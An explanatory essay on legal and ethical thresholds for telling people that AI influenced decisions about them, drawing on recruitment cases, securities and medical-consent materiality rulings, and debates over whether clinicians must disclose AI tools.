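# When AI's Influence on a Decision Must Be Disclosed to the Person Affected

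## What a disclosure threshold decides

A disclosure threshold is the rule that determines when an organisation or professional must tell someone that AI had a part in a decision about them. The person affected may be a patient, job applicant, borrower, client or party to a lawsuit. Often a human makes the decision after looking at an AI system's output about the case: a score, ranking, label, recommendation, prediction or summary. Disclosure rules differ mostly in how much the output must have influenced the decision before the person must be told.

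The question comes up more and more often. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, reports in *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) that 70% of employers in one survey expect to use more AI and automation in recruitment over the next five years. Lawmakers have not settled on an answer. In May 2026, Colorado repealed and replaced a standard it had enacted only two years earlier, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

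People affected by a decision mostly have to guess whether AI influenced it. Revealing Reality's *Understanding public perceptions towards automated decision-making in recruitment* (2025), a study for the ICO, drew on focus groups with 33 British job seekers. Most assumed that automated decisions were common, and some inferred them from signs such as a suspiciously fast rejection. None could recall an employer telling them. They pictured a machine deciding the early stages and a human the later ones, and at first did not consider that the two might decide together, which is the case where disclosure thresholds are hardest to apply.

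### Why there is a threshold at all

People who know that AI influenced a decision about them have more ways to respond to it. A patient can ask for a reading without the software, or go elsewhere. A borrower can point out that the data behind a score belongs to someone else with the same name. A rejected applicant can ask a human to review the application.

From 2015 to 2020, the UK Home Office used a "visa streaming" tool that sorted applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officials gave closer scrutiny to those with higher ratings. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, recounts that the practice stayed unknown until 2020, when two campaigning organisations challenged it as discriminatory. Without notice, applicants had no way to object to their ratings for about five years. The Home Office defended the tool by saying it was "only used to allocate applications,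 not to decide them", but dropped it in August 2020, before a court could hear the case.

Disclosure needs a threshold because software is used in nearly every decision an office makes, and most of it has no bearing on the result. Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, excludes calculators, spell-checking, databases and spam filters by name. If every letter carried the same sentence about AI, an applicant rejected because of a ranking and one whose rejection letter was only spell-checked would read the same notice, and neither could tell from it whether AI had affected the result.

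The evidence in these sources that people stop reading such notices is thin but consistent. A recruiter at an agency told Revealing Reality that few candidates read the privacy policy on a careers site. The ICO's *Key findings*, from its work with employers, describes privacy notices that often gave only general information about the tools or just pointed to another company's policy. Neither the recruiter's impression nor the regulator's reading of documents measures what candidates did with a notice. Still, a notice too general to distinguish one case from another probably gives its reader little to act on.

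### Seriousness, influence and materiality

Three separate questions hide inside the phrase "AI made a significant difference".

- Seriousness: how much is at stake for the affected person? A refused mortgage is serious, and the time slot for an interview usually isn't.
- Influence: what difference did the output make, compared with what the decision-maker would have decided without it?
- Materiality to the recipient: would a reasonable person in the recipient's position find the information important to a choice they face?

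The answers can conflict. Palmiotto reports that Norway's immigration directorate lets software grant applications for citizenship and family residence, while a caseworker handles every application the software does not approve. For a successful applicant, the stakes are very high and no human took part in the decision, yet it's hard to see what choice disclosure would affect, since the applicant already has what they asked for. In another case, a radiologist runs a patient's scan through software, then writes exactly the report she would have written without it. The software had no influence on the report, but a patient who distrusts AI might still choose another clinic if she knew it had been used.

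Legal definitions often combine these questions in one phrase. In the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, automated decision-making means decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have "legal or similarly significant effects". The word "solely" concerns influence and the rest concerns seriousness, so a decision can fall outside the definition for two unrelated reasons. American bills more often keep the two apart. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Report Supplement* (2024), a side-by-side table from a Washington think tank, sorts their definitions under two headings, the context of the decision and the role of the AI system, neither of which covers whether the person would want to know. The bills cover much the same contexts (jobs, credit, housing, health care) but differ on the AI's role. AI had to be a "substantial factor" in Colorado's 2024 law, a "key factor" in Californian draft rules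 and a "controlling factor" in a Virginian bill that never defined the term.

The word "material" adds to the problem because it has two meanings. In Colorado's new phrase "materially influence," it describes how much weight the output has in the decision. Lawyers for doctors and investors use it for information that would matter to the person receiving it. An output can be material in either sense without meeting the other.

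### Notice before, notice after, and reasons

Timing changes what a notice can contain and what a person can do with it. A notice given before a decision lets the person refuse, where refusal is possible, or ask for a different process, but it can only be general because nobody has decided anything yet. A notice given afterward can describe the AI's output and the part it played, so it is the kind that helps someone correct an error or contest the result.

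An explanation differs from disclosure because it gives the reasons for the outcome. A bank can fully explain a refusal ("your income is too low for this loan") without mentioning that software assessed the application, or disclose the software without saying why the loan was refused. According to Palmiotto, European data protection law separates the two. It gives people a right to information about automated decisions both before and after they are made, but scholars still disagree about whether it also gives them a right to an explanation of the particular decision.

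Under Colorado's new law, notice before a decision can be much less specific than notice after an adverse one. An organisation can give advance notice through a prominent public posting or a link near the point of contact. After an adverse outcome, it has thirty days to send a plain-language description of the decision and the technology's role in it.

Whether an AI tool influenced a decision is settled only once the decision has been made, so the threshold for giving notice beforehand can't depend on actual influence. It has to depend on how the organisation plans to use the tool or on what the tool could do. Only a duty to disclose afterwards can depend on how the tool's output affected the particular decision, and someone then has to find out what that effect was.

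### Replacement, contribution and any use

Most thresholds belong to one of three families, although the statutes use their own words for them.

- Under a replacement test, the duty to disclose arises only when the system takes the place of human judgment, wholly or nearly so.
- Under a contribution test, it arises when the output was one real factor in the decision, even if a human decided.
- Under an any-use test, it arises whenever AI had a part in the process, whatever its effect.

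All three thresholds concern the AI's influence, but they differ in how much they require. A legislature can combine any of them with a separate limit on how serious the decision must be, so it might require notice of any AI use in hiring but no notice in scheduling. Materiality to the recipient is a different kind of test, because a rule based on it starts from the recipient's choices rather than the decision-maker's reasoning.

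The thresholds also require different kinds of proof. An organisation can usually answer the any-use question from a list of the software it runs. To assess replacement, it has to check whether its staff opened the file, took the time to consider the output and had the authority to disagree with it. Contribution is difficult to prove because the organisation has to explain what led a particular person to a conclusion, and that person may not know.

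### Four rejected applicants

An invented case makes the differences easier to see. A firm receives 400 applications for a job. A tool scores them all, and a recruiter opens only the top 60. The firm rejects all four of these applicants:

- Ana ranked 300th, and nobody read her file.
- Ben was in the top 60, but the tool labelled him "not recommended", and the recruiter saw the label before reading his file.
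- Chloe had the same label, but the recruiter read her file and wrote down a rejection before seeing it.
- Dev's application came before the recruiter as an AI summary with no score on it. The recruiter read the summary, never opened the file, and rejected him.

(A high rank and a poor label can go together, if the pool is weak or the bar for a recommendation is high.)

The set-up is plausible. In one example from the ICO's findings, a company receives around 10,000 applications for 100 places. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports frequent signs that hiring managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In its case study, a manager sees candidates rated red, amber or green, concentrates on the greens, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them.

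The ranking alone decided Ana's case. A recruiter who read her file might have rejected her too, since most of the 400 were going to fail anyway. But no human formed any view of her, so the score could not have been an aid to human judgment. Recruiters did read other applicants' files in the same round. *Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021) lists this among the complications of decisions made in stages: a process can have adequate human input in general and still be automatic for some people.

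The recruiter did read Ben's application, but already knew the tool's verdict. That creates a risk of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence points against it. People may do this because a computer's recommendation can seem infallible and because following it lets them minimise their own responsibility (Zuiderveen Borgesius, *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, 2018). The strength of the effect appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Experiments show that AI recommendations sway reviewers, but none of them can establish whether this recruiter would have taken Ben without the label.

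Agreement between a person and a machine doesn't settle whether the machine influenced the decision. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decisions but frequently followed the rating, which the EDPS treats as a classic case of automation bias. That may well be right, but some officers might have reached the same view unaided, and a count of agreements can't distinguish them from officers the rating swayed. A tool can also influence a decision without causing bias, as when a recruiter gives sensible weight to a reliable label.

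The tool had no influence on the decision about Chloe because its label happened to match what was already on the page. A label of "recommended" might have led the recruiter to take a second look at her file, so the tool could have mattered.

Dev's case is the hardest to classify. No output ranked him down or advised against him, and the recruiter exercised as much judgment as anyone can on a page of text. If the summary was faithful, the AI probably didn't change the outcome. But if it dropped the one qualification that fitted the job, the recruiter couldn't weigh it and had no reason to suspect that it was missing. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 American recruiters late in 2025 and found a similar pattern across the whole hiring process. The recruiters believed that they had the final authority, but generative AI wrote the job qualifications, interview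 rubrics and candidate summaries they used to decide. The study rests on recruiters' recollections, so it can't show how many rejections would have gone the other way without AI, but it does cast doubt on whether a recruiter's sincere "I decided" is good evidence about influence.

The firm's records could look identical for all four applicants, each showing a rejection, the recruiter's name and a date. Even Ana's entry could be technically true, if the recruiter selected the bottom 340 applications and pressed the button. The ICO describes candidates who are rejected because of a low automated score, even though the rejection comes "by the click of a human hiring manager".

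Notice would also be more useful to some of them than to others. Ana could ask for someone to read her application. Ben could ask for a second reader who hasn't seen the label, and Dev could ask for the summary and check it against his file. Chloe has nothing to contest as far as the tool is concerned, but she might still want to know that the firm holds a "not recommended" label for her, particularly if she means to apply there again.

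## The reasonable investor and the reasonable patient: where materiality comes from

Chloe might want to know about a label that had no effect on her application. A threshold based on influence can't take account of that wish, but one based on materiality to the recipient can, because it depends on what a reasonable person in her position would want to know. Courts developed the idea of materiality in disputes unrelated to AI, many about shareholders' votes and patients' operations.

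The idea also applies outside those two fields. In *Universal Health Services, Inc. v. United States* (2016), a ruling on false claims for government payment, the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that materiality concerns "the effect on the likely or actual behavior of the recipient". A court therefore has to consider what the person who didn't get the information might have done with it.

### What a shareholder would want to know

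In 1969 National Industries bought 34% of TSC Industries and placed five of its own people on TSC's ten-member board. The board then proposed selling everything TSC owned to National, and the two firms sent shareholders a proxy statement, the document that asks for their votes. Shareholders approved the sale, but one of them, Northway, sued because the statement had left out facts about National's control and about how good the price was. In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide how important a fact must be before leaving it out breaks the law.

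A lower court had treated as material any fact that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. The justices thought this standard was too low, because managers who feared a lawsuit over any omission might disclose everything and "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". They held that an omitted fact is material only if there is a "substantial likelihood" that it would matter to a reasonable shareholder deciding how to vote.

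Northway only had to show that a missing fact would have been important to a reasonable shareholder deciding how to vote, or would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available. It didn't have to prove that the fact would have changed anyone's vote. Nobody can be certain afterwards how a vote would have gone, and the justices resolved that doubt in favour of shareholders, partly because management controls what goes into the statement.

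That last phrase hurt Northway's case. The statement hadn't mentioned that National's president chaired TSC's board, but it had disclosed the 34% stake, the five directors and the jobs they held at National, so readers already knew that National had some influence. The justices didn't find the chairmanship so obviously important that they could decide the question without a trial. In a footnote they added that leaving out the stake and the directors would have been materially misleading whether or not National controlled TSC. The footnote is useful for thinking about AI-assisted decisions because an affected person can sometimes learn that a tool could have swayed the outcome, but much more rarely that it did.

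### Uncertain events

Some facts matter only if something else happens. Basic Incorporated had been in contact with another company about a merger since September 1976. In 1977 and 1978 it publicly denied three times that negotiations were under way. In December 1978 its board endorsed an offer of $46 a share, and investors who had sold for less in the meantime sued. Basic argued that merger talks aren't material until the companies agree on price and structure, because so many collapse before then.

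The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that cut-off in *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988). The Court reasoned that investors can understand that a merger may fall through, and that a rule can be easy for managers to follow without reflecting what investors care about. The materiality of an uncertain event depends on its probability balanced against its magnitude. A merger in which a small company disappears is the biggest event for that company, so news of it can become material while the merger is still unlikely.

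Prices from the case and some invented probabilities can illustrate the balancing. Basic's shares traded at $20 in October 1977, so an offer of $46 meant a gain of $26. Suppose an investor had learned then of a 10% chance of such an offer, and expected the price to stay at $20 otherwise. The news would have been worth 0.10 × $26 = $2.60 a share, or 13% of the price. Suppose the company was also 90% likely to win a supply contract worth an extra $1 a share. That news would have been worth 0.90 × $1 = $0.90, or 4.5%. The merger news would have been worth almost three times as much as the contract news, even though the merger was much less likely. If the chance of a merger were only 1%, the news would be worth 26 cents a share, and a reasonable investor might well ignore it.

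The justices did not make any such calculation or set a cut-off. They quoted with approval an advisory committee's warning that nobody can reduce materiality to a numerical formula.

The reasoning applies fairly naturally to people affected by AI-influenced decisions. A one-in-ten chance that someone was denied a mortgage because of a faulty score is probably more worth knowing about than the near-certainty that software picked her appointment time.

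The legal duty doesn't carry over, because these rules protect investors and neither ruling gives a borrower or a job applicant any right to information about a decision on their case. Even for investors, materiality isn't enough by itself. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in the Basic case that silence isn't misleading unless the company has a duty to disclose. A rule about AI can borrow the materiality test from securities law, but the duty has to come from a statute or a professional rule.

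### What a patient would want to know

Doctors owe a duty of disclosure to the person the decision is about, and courts have disagreed mainly over who sets its extent. Under the professional standard, a doctor must tell patients what a reasonable doctor would customarily tell them. The Kansas Supreme Court stated it in roughly these terms in 1960. British judges applied a version that allowed a doctor to stay silent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepted the silence. The patient-based standard is instead based on what a reasonable patient would want to know. *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2020) found that American jurisdictions were split roughly evenly between the two standards.

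The classic statement of the patient-based standard is the D.C. Circuit's *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). Jerry Canterbury was nineteen and had severe back pain, and his surgeon recommended spinal surgery. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, the surgeon replied "not anymore than any other operation". The day after surgery, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and a few hours later he was paralysed from the waist down. The surgeon testified that paralysis follows about 1% of these operations. He thought telling patients about this risk was bad practice because it might deter them from surgery they needed.

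The judges refused to let professional custom determine what doctors must tell patients. They doubted that any real custom existed, and suspected that medical witnesses would simply describe their own habits. Their more basic objection was that the decision to have an operation belongs to the patient, and a doctor who controls what the patient hears takes over part of that decision. So they held that a risk is material if a reasonable patient, in the situation the doctor knows or should know about, would probably give it weight when deciding whether to go ahead.

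This falls well short of telling patients everything. Doctors needn't mention dangers that people of average sophistication already know about, such as infection. They may also stay silent in an emergency, or when disclosure itself would seriously harm the patient. The judges also rejected a duty to disclose whatever the individual patient would think important. That rule would suit patients best, but doctors would have to guess what each patient thought important.

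The UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) moved partway towards that rule. Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, expecting her first baby. In diabetic mothers there is a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders will be too wide to pass through the pelvis without medical intervention. Her obstetrician, who thought the chance of serious injury to the baby was very small, didn't mention this risk. She said that if she raised such risks "everyone would ask for a caesarean section". The baby's shoulder got stuck during the birth. He was deprived of oxygen and has cerebral palsy.

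The Scottish courts had found for the health board because expert witnesses considered the silence reasonable. The UK Supreme Court reversed them and abandoned the professional standard for advice about risks. Under the new test, a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor is or should be aware that this particular patient would. The judges took the second part of the test from an Australian case in which an operation on a patient already blind in one eye carried a risk of blindness in the other.

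As in the Basic case, the judges said that percentages alone couldn't decide whether a risk was material. Materiality also depends on how the harm would affect the patient's life and what alternatives she has. Like the American justices who warned of an avalanche of information, they said that "bombarding the patient with technical information" doesn't fulfil the duty.

The obstetrician did not mention the risk because she expected patients to choose differently if they knew about it. That expectation counted against her, because it showed that the risk was important to their choice. By the same logic, an employer who keeps quiet about a scoring tool because applicants would object to it has good evidence that the tool is material to them.

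The second limb suits a conversation better than a mass mailing. A company writing to thousands of shareholders has to imagine a typical reader, as does an employer drafting a notice for its careers page. But when an applicant writes in to ask whether software will score her interview, the employer knows what she cares about. Under a similar limb in American tort law, which the U.S. Supreme Court cited in its ruling on false claims, a matter can be material because the speaker knows that this recipient considers it important, even if a reasonable person wouldn't.

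### Wanting to know and acting differently

A patient who wasn't told something material can still lose in court. According to Cohen, a patient bringing an American consent claim must show that the doctor failed to disclose a specific risk covered by the governing standard, and that the risk then occurred. She must also prove causation, meaning that she, or a prudent person in her position, would not have gone ahead if she had known of the risk. The claim fails if an exception applies, such as an emergency.

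Causation is harder to show than materiality, because many patients would take a 1% risk of paralysis seriously and still have the operation. The D.C. Circuit asked what a prudent person would have decided, because an injured patient's own answer is hardly more than a guess, influenced by what has happened since. The UK Supreme Court asked what Montgomery herself would probably have done, and relied heavily on the obstetrician's evidence that Montgomery would have requested a caesarean.

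These requirements limit what consent law can do about undisclosed AI, the subject of Cohen's article. A patient whose treatment went well has no injury to sue over, even if the doctor used AI without saying so. A disclosure rule doesn't have to include the same requirements. A legislature can require notice of anything material and fine those who don't give it, without proof that a particular person would have acted differently.

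### Influence without materiality, and the reverse

Materiality and influence often go together, since a common reason to want to know about a tool is that it may have swayed the result. Two invented cases show how much they can diverge.

A surgeon is about to close a wound with one of two equivalent brands of thread. The hospital's software recommends the other brand because more of it is in stock, and she switches. The recommendation changed her decision, but hardly any patient would care.

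A lender interviews a mortgage applicant by video and runs the recording through software that rates honesty from facial expressions. The loan officer thinks the rating is nonsense, ignores it, and refuses the loan because the applicant earns too little. Many people would still object to having software rate their honesty from their face, and an applicant who had known in advance could have gone to another lender.

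A pure contribution test would require notice about the thread but not about the honesty rating. A test of materiality to the recipient would require the opposite. Which is better depends on the purpose of the notice. If the notice is meant to help people choose whom to deal with, the mortgage applicant has the stronger claim to it. Someone trying to find out where software is changing decisions would learn more from notice about the thread, even though the thread is trivial.

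Materiality is a weaker test than influence in one respect, because it can fade as attitudes change. If patients came to think of AI readings the way they think of blood tests, AI use could stop being material to them while its influence on doctors stayed the same or grew. Canterbury's exception for commonly known dangers could also weaken the duty to disclose as AI use becomes familiar. It would give an employer only a weak argument against notifying applicants, though. Most of the job seekers in Revealing Reality's focus groups already assumed that automated decisions were common, but knowing that many employers use such tools doesn't tell an applicant whether a particular employer does.

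### When the recipient has no choice left

The shareholder is deciding how to vote, the investor whether to sell, and the patient whether to have the operation. A rejected job applicant has no comparable decision to make, so on a strict reading, nothing about the AI's role is material to her any more. The employer also never needed her agreement to reject her, whereas a surgeon needs the patient's consent to operate.

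One way around this is to consider the point when the person still had a choice. Courts do this for investors and patients, who usually sue long after they have sold their shares or had their operations. A job applicant has that choice before she applies, when she can still look elsewhere. But she may have little real choice if she needs the job or if most employers in her field use similar tools.

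The AI's role can also be material after a job applicant is rejected, if she still has choices to make. She might ask for a human to reconsider, correct a mistake in her record, complain to a regulator, or rewrite her CV before trying again. How material the AI's role is depends partly on which of these options the law gives her. Learning about the AI's score may do little for her if nobody has to look at her application again, but it is much more useful if the employer must reconsider on request. This reasoning is somewhat circular, because a legislature that creates a right to human review also makes the AI's role material. So materiality can't settle by itself whether people should receive notice after a decision.

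One could also argue that a rejected person deserves to know how the decision was made, even if she can't act on the knowledge. The UK Supreme Court appealed to the dignity of patients, but it was referring to patients who had a treatment to accept or refuse. An argument from dignity alone may be good, but it needs its own defence because the materiality cases don't provide one.

For the choices that remain, whether AI influenced the decision is often the most useful thing for her to know. Before applying, she might avoid an employer simply because it uses a scoring tool, but once it has rejected her, there is little point in contesting the decision over a score that had no effect on it.

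## Whether clinicians must tell patients about AI

Cohen doubts that the law of informed consent requires doctors to tell patients they have consulted an AI system, even though a patient, unlike a rejected job applicant, usually still has a choice to make. He imagines a man with prostate cancer whose doctor recommends surgery rather than monitoring. She explains the operation's risks in detail but doesn't mention that software recommended surgery after analysing his age, tumour size and medical record. On Cohen's reading of American case law, she has probably done nothing unlawful.

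### Why American consent law rarely requires disclosure

Most consent cases concern a risk of the procedure that the doctor didn't disclose, and a software recommendation isn't that kind of risk. Cohen therefore turns to three groups of borderline cases, in which patients complained that they hadn't known something about the doctor.

- Experience: a Wisconsin patient became quadriplegic after aneurysm surgery, and the state's supreme court held that a reasonable patient would have wanted to know how little experience the surgeon had with that operation. If software enables a general doctor to do a specialist's work, patients might similarly want to know that the doctor lacks the specialist's training. But most American courts reject any duty to disclose experience, because they treat only facts about the procedure as material.
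- Substitution: a New Jersey patient asked for a particular urologist, and two of the urologist's colleagues operated while he was off duty. The state's supreme court held that patients have a right to know who will operate. Software that in effect makes the diagnosis looks a little like an undisclosed substitute, but much less so if the doctor weighs its output with everything else.
- Conflicts of interest: a Californian doctor removed a patient's spleen without saying that he planned to develop a cell line from it. The state's supreme court required disclosure because the plan might have affected his medical judgment. Software affects judgment too, but hospitals are supposed to buy it for the patient's benefit. The comparison works better if a hospital bought it to cut costs.

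None of these comparisons is very persuasive, and Cohen thinks AI is more like the other sources doctors draw on, such as half-remembered lectures, journal articles and the outcomes of their last thirty patients. No court expects doctors to list all of these. If AI is one more such input, neither the professional standard nor the patient-based one requires doctors to mention it.

Cohen argues that doctors need not disclose their use of an AI system merely because they can't explain its output. Patients would surely want to know if their doctor had consulted a Magic 8-Ball, whose answers the doctor may be equally unable to explain. But doctors also prescribe aspirin without telling patients that they don't know how it works, because they have good reason to believe that it does, often because a regulator has approved it. The same can be true of software. This suggests a rule that doctors must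 disclose AI only when it lacks such backing. Cohen asks why, if the aim is to have the software properly tested, not require the testing directly.

He allows that a claim is more plausible when the system is opaque, when its output plays an outsized role in the decision, when the hospital uses it to save money, or when the case involves surgery. Some states limit the consent duty to surgery and other invasive procedures. Few patients would think to ask whether their doctor relied on AI, but one who asks and gets a false denial may have a stronger claim, because a handful of states allow claims against doctors who misstate their credentials when asked. At least one court, however, rejected a claim over misstated credentials and suggested suing for fraud instead.

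The law seems to have changed little since Cohen wrote in 2020. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, explains in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025) that case law is still limited and current doctrine doesn't necessarily require disclosure in most cases.

### Risk, rights and autonomy

Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, argues that clinicians have no moral duty to tell patients when they use such software. He rejects four arguments for such a duty. He asks only whether staying silent is wrong, not whether telling patients would be better. He also considers only software that advises clinicians and doesn't keep learning after its release.

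According to the argument from risk, doctors must disclose their use of medical AI because patients are entitled to decide whether to accept substantial risks to their health. Proponents argue that AI creates such risks because attackers can feed it manipulated images, it can lose accuracy in a new hospital, and it can work less well for some ethnic groups. Hatherley thinks the danger from attackers is exaggerated, since their most likely aim is insurance fraud. He argues that hospitals should fix, restrict or stop using an unreliable system rather than ask patients to accept the risk. He adds that nobody expects doctors to disclose their own biases.

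Fixing the system is good advice when software is defective, but even a well-tested system makes some errors, and the surgeon in Canterbury had to disclose the risk of an operation that nobody proposed to ban. On bias, Hatherley reports the philosopher Maximilian Kiener's reply that biased software is more dangerous than a biased doctor because it is opaque and its users become less vigilant. Hatherley answers that experts tend to distrust algorithms. A 2023 study offers some evidence against him. According to a Californian legislator quoted in the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), clinicians' diagnostic accuracy in the study fell from 73% to 62% when they had help from a systematically biased model. One study can't show that software is more biased than doctors, but distrust evidently didn't protect those clinicians from the model's errors.

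According to the argument from rights, patients may refuse any diagnosis or treatment plan that involves AI, and they can't refuse what they don't know about. Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm derive this right from a broader right to act on rational concerns about the future, such as AI diagnosis becoming a monopoly. Hatherley objects that the broader right would cover far too much. People have rational concerns about managed care, the American system in which insurers control the costs of treatment, but nobody thinks they have a right to be treated outside it. And once AI is built into ordinary scanners, a hospital would have to keep a second set of machines for patients who refuse it. Ploug and Holm suggest that patients could then demand less AI instead of none, which Hatherley takes as a sign that the right is weak.

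Hospitals don't seem to owe everyone a version of care without AI. Telling a patient about AI can still be useful when she has no right to refuse it, because she can get a second opinion or go elsewhere. In *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026) would tell patients even when they can't refuse, since some patients value knowing.

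According to the argument from autonomy, AI can interfere with a decision that doctor and patient should make together. IBM's Watson for Oncology, for example, ranked cancer treatments by how long they were likely to extend life, although some patients care more about quality of life. An opaque system may also leave the doctor unable to explain why she chose one diagnosis over another. Hatherley replies that textbooks have values built into them too, and that a doctor who knows about such built-in values can still discuss the options properly. Telling the patient about an opaque system also doesn't enable the doctor to explain its reasoning.

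This is probably his strongest reply. The cancer patient needs to hear that one treatment offers a longer life and another a better quality of life, and the doctor can tell him so without mentioning software. But the reply works only if the doctor knows which of these the software gives more weight. If she doesn't, she can't warn the patient, and he is more likely to ask about it if he knows she used software.

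### The argument from materiality

Hatherley attributes the fourth argument to Jessica Findley and colleagues. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Information is likely to be material if hearing it would lead a substantial number of patients to change their decision about treatment.
2. Hearing that AI was involved would have this effect, because many patients have strong views about AI and people tend to avoid relying on algorithms.
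3. Consent isn't informed if the doctor withholds material information, so doctors must disclose AI.

Hatherley's first objection repeats Cohen's point that doctors don't list their other inputs. Stein and colleagues reply that AI tools differ from a textbook or a colleague in four ways. They are harder to explain, the evidence that they help is inconsistent, they usually prompt an action where a book only informs, and they nearly always appear without the doctor asking. Lack of explanation is a weak ground, given the aspirin example. The last two differences are more persuasive, because a doctor doesn't get unrequested drug recommendations for a particular patient from a textbook. But they don't apply to software that a doctor consults to look something up, which is a lot like a book.

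Hatherley also objects that patients' reactions can't determine what doctors ought to disclose. In a homophobic society, many patients might refuse treatment if they learned that their doctor was gay, but it would be absurd to conclude that gay doctors must tell them. This is a strong objection to any rule based on how many patients would change their minds. It is weaker against the legal test, which refers to a reasonable patient and so lets a court disregard prejudice. Unlike a doctor's sexuality, the software's accuracy affects whether the diagnosis is right.

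He next objects that nobody has shown that patients would change their minds. Researchers have observed people avoiding algorithms, but not avoiding doctors who use them. This is a fair criticism of the second premise. But the first premise sets a stricter standard than the Canterbury test, under which a fact can be material without changing the decision. A patient might take the software's role seriously, ask more questions because of it, and then accept the treatment. The argument would be nearly as strong without the prediction that patients would change their decisions.

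Finally, Hatherley argues that a reasonable patient wouldn't mind, because aversion to algorithms is irrational. It is irrational to reject an algorithm that one knows to be better, but a patient often can't tell whether it is. Hatherley himself describes systems that lose accuracy in new settings, and many that perform better on white patients than on others. A Black patient has good reason to ask whether the software that assessed her mole was tested on skin like hers, and she can't ask if nobody has told her that software was used. In Britain, the second limb of the Montgomery test would strengthen her case for being told if her doctor knew of her concern.

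So the argument still holds for some tools, mainly those whose errors could change a serious decision and whose reliability for the particular patient is in doubt. It doesn't show that doctors must disclose every tool, and Hatherley is probably right that they have no such general duty.

### What patients want to know

*Public Attitudes Toward Notification of Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Platt, Nong and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of the surveys here, of 2,021 American adults in the summer of 2023. When asked how true it was that being notified about AI in their care was important to them, 62.7% chose "very true" and 4.8% chose "not at all true", with an average of 3.39 on a four-point scale. An earlier survey with the same scale found slightly weaker demand for notice about the use of people's health information (3.15) and biological samples (3.13). The 2023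 question covered all AI in health care at once, so the answers can't show which uses people had in mind.

Stein and colleagues surveyed 21 members of patient advisory councils in an American hospital network and interviewed 20 of them. On a five-point scale, members agreed strongly that all patients should be informed about AI in their care (4.48) but were close to neutral on a right to opt out (3.33). They were hardly typical patients, since 17 had at least a bachelor's degree and 20 were white.

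In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, 28 participants, or two-thirds, rated it important or very important to be told about every use of AI in their care. But some in the focus groups were content not to hear about minor uses such as scheduling. Patients in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* disagreed with one another. One compared the doctor to a plumber, whose tools don't concern the customer. Another wanted to know whether the physician's "opinion has also been influenced by artificial intelligence", which goes beyond asking whether AI was used.

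These studies all record what people say they want to know, but none tests whether the information would change a decision. Cohen proposed testing this by giving people the same medical story with and without the detail about AI, then comparing how many accept the treatment. He also warned that the results would soon be out of date, partly because a disclosure rule would change patients' beliefs about how common AI is.

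### Whether disclosure lets hospitals off the hook

Hatherley believes a duty to disclose could harm patients. A hospital that had told patients about a poorly tested system could claim to have met its responsibility, and a doctor might feel free to rely on the system too much. The patient would then bear a risk that the hospital, the regulator or the developer should have removed.

He gives no example of this happening, but the way hospitals obtain consent makes it plausible. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* describes forms so long and complex that patients rarely read or understand them. Patients have to accept them or go without care at that clinic. Almost no patients would learn about AI from a sentence deep in such a form, but the hospital could cite it later.

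A patient's consent to the use of AI may not help a clinician accused of careless treatment. Someone who consents to an operation accepts that careful surgery can go wrong, but does not excuse careless surgery. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a review of the legal and ethical issues, likewise describes consent as "a process rather than a liability waiver".

Not disclosing the use of AI can also protect a hospital, because a patient who doesn't know that software misread her scan has little reason to ask how the hospital tested it. Similarly, British visa applicants couldn't object to ratings they had never heard of. One participant in the cardiovascular study wanted notice partly for this reason: "if something goes wrong, I will know who to contact".

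Hatherley's point is a good argument against accepting disclosure as a substitute for testing and supervision, but a weaker one against disclosure itself, because a legislature can require both. In the summer of 2026, California legislators were considering AB 1979, a bill that would require health facilities to take reasonable steps to ensure that clinicians can still exercise independent judgment when software informs their care. Telling the patient about the software wouldn't satisfy that duty. The bill was weaker by then, because amendments had removed a requirement for facilities to ensure that no clinical decision rests solely on the software's output, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences.

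### Matching the notice to the tool

Several proposals avoid a single rule for all medical AI, including one that Michelle Mello and colleagues at Stanford published in the medical journal JAMA. As Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) explains, it deals with tools that a human oversees, because autonomous AI is rare in health care. Mello and colleagues point out that doctors already use automatic heart-trace readers and risk calculators without telling patients. But they also cite surveys in which 60% of American adults would be uncomfortable with their doctor relying on AI, which suggests that many patients would see AI differently. They still reject disclosure of every tool because it would be impractical and could overwhelm patients, according to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*.

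A framework by Rose and Shapiro (2024), in *An Ethically Supported Framework for Determining Patient Notification and Informed Consent Practices*, gives hospital administrators a scoring system. It sorts tools into three levels, and depending on the score the hospital needs to do nothing, notify patients or obtain their consent. Ohio University's *Heritage College of Osteopathic Medicine researcher tackles ethics of AI* (2024) lists the five criteria:

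- how independently the tool makes decisions
- how far it departs from established medical practice
- whether it interacts directly with patients
- how much risk it adds to their care
- how difficult notification or consent would be in practice

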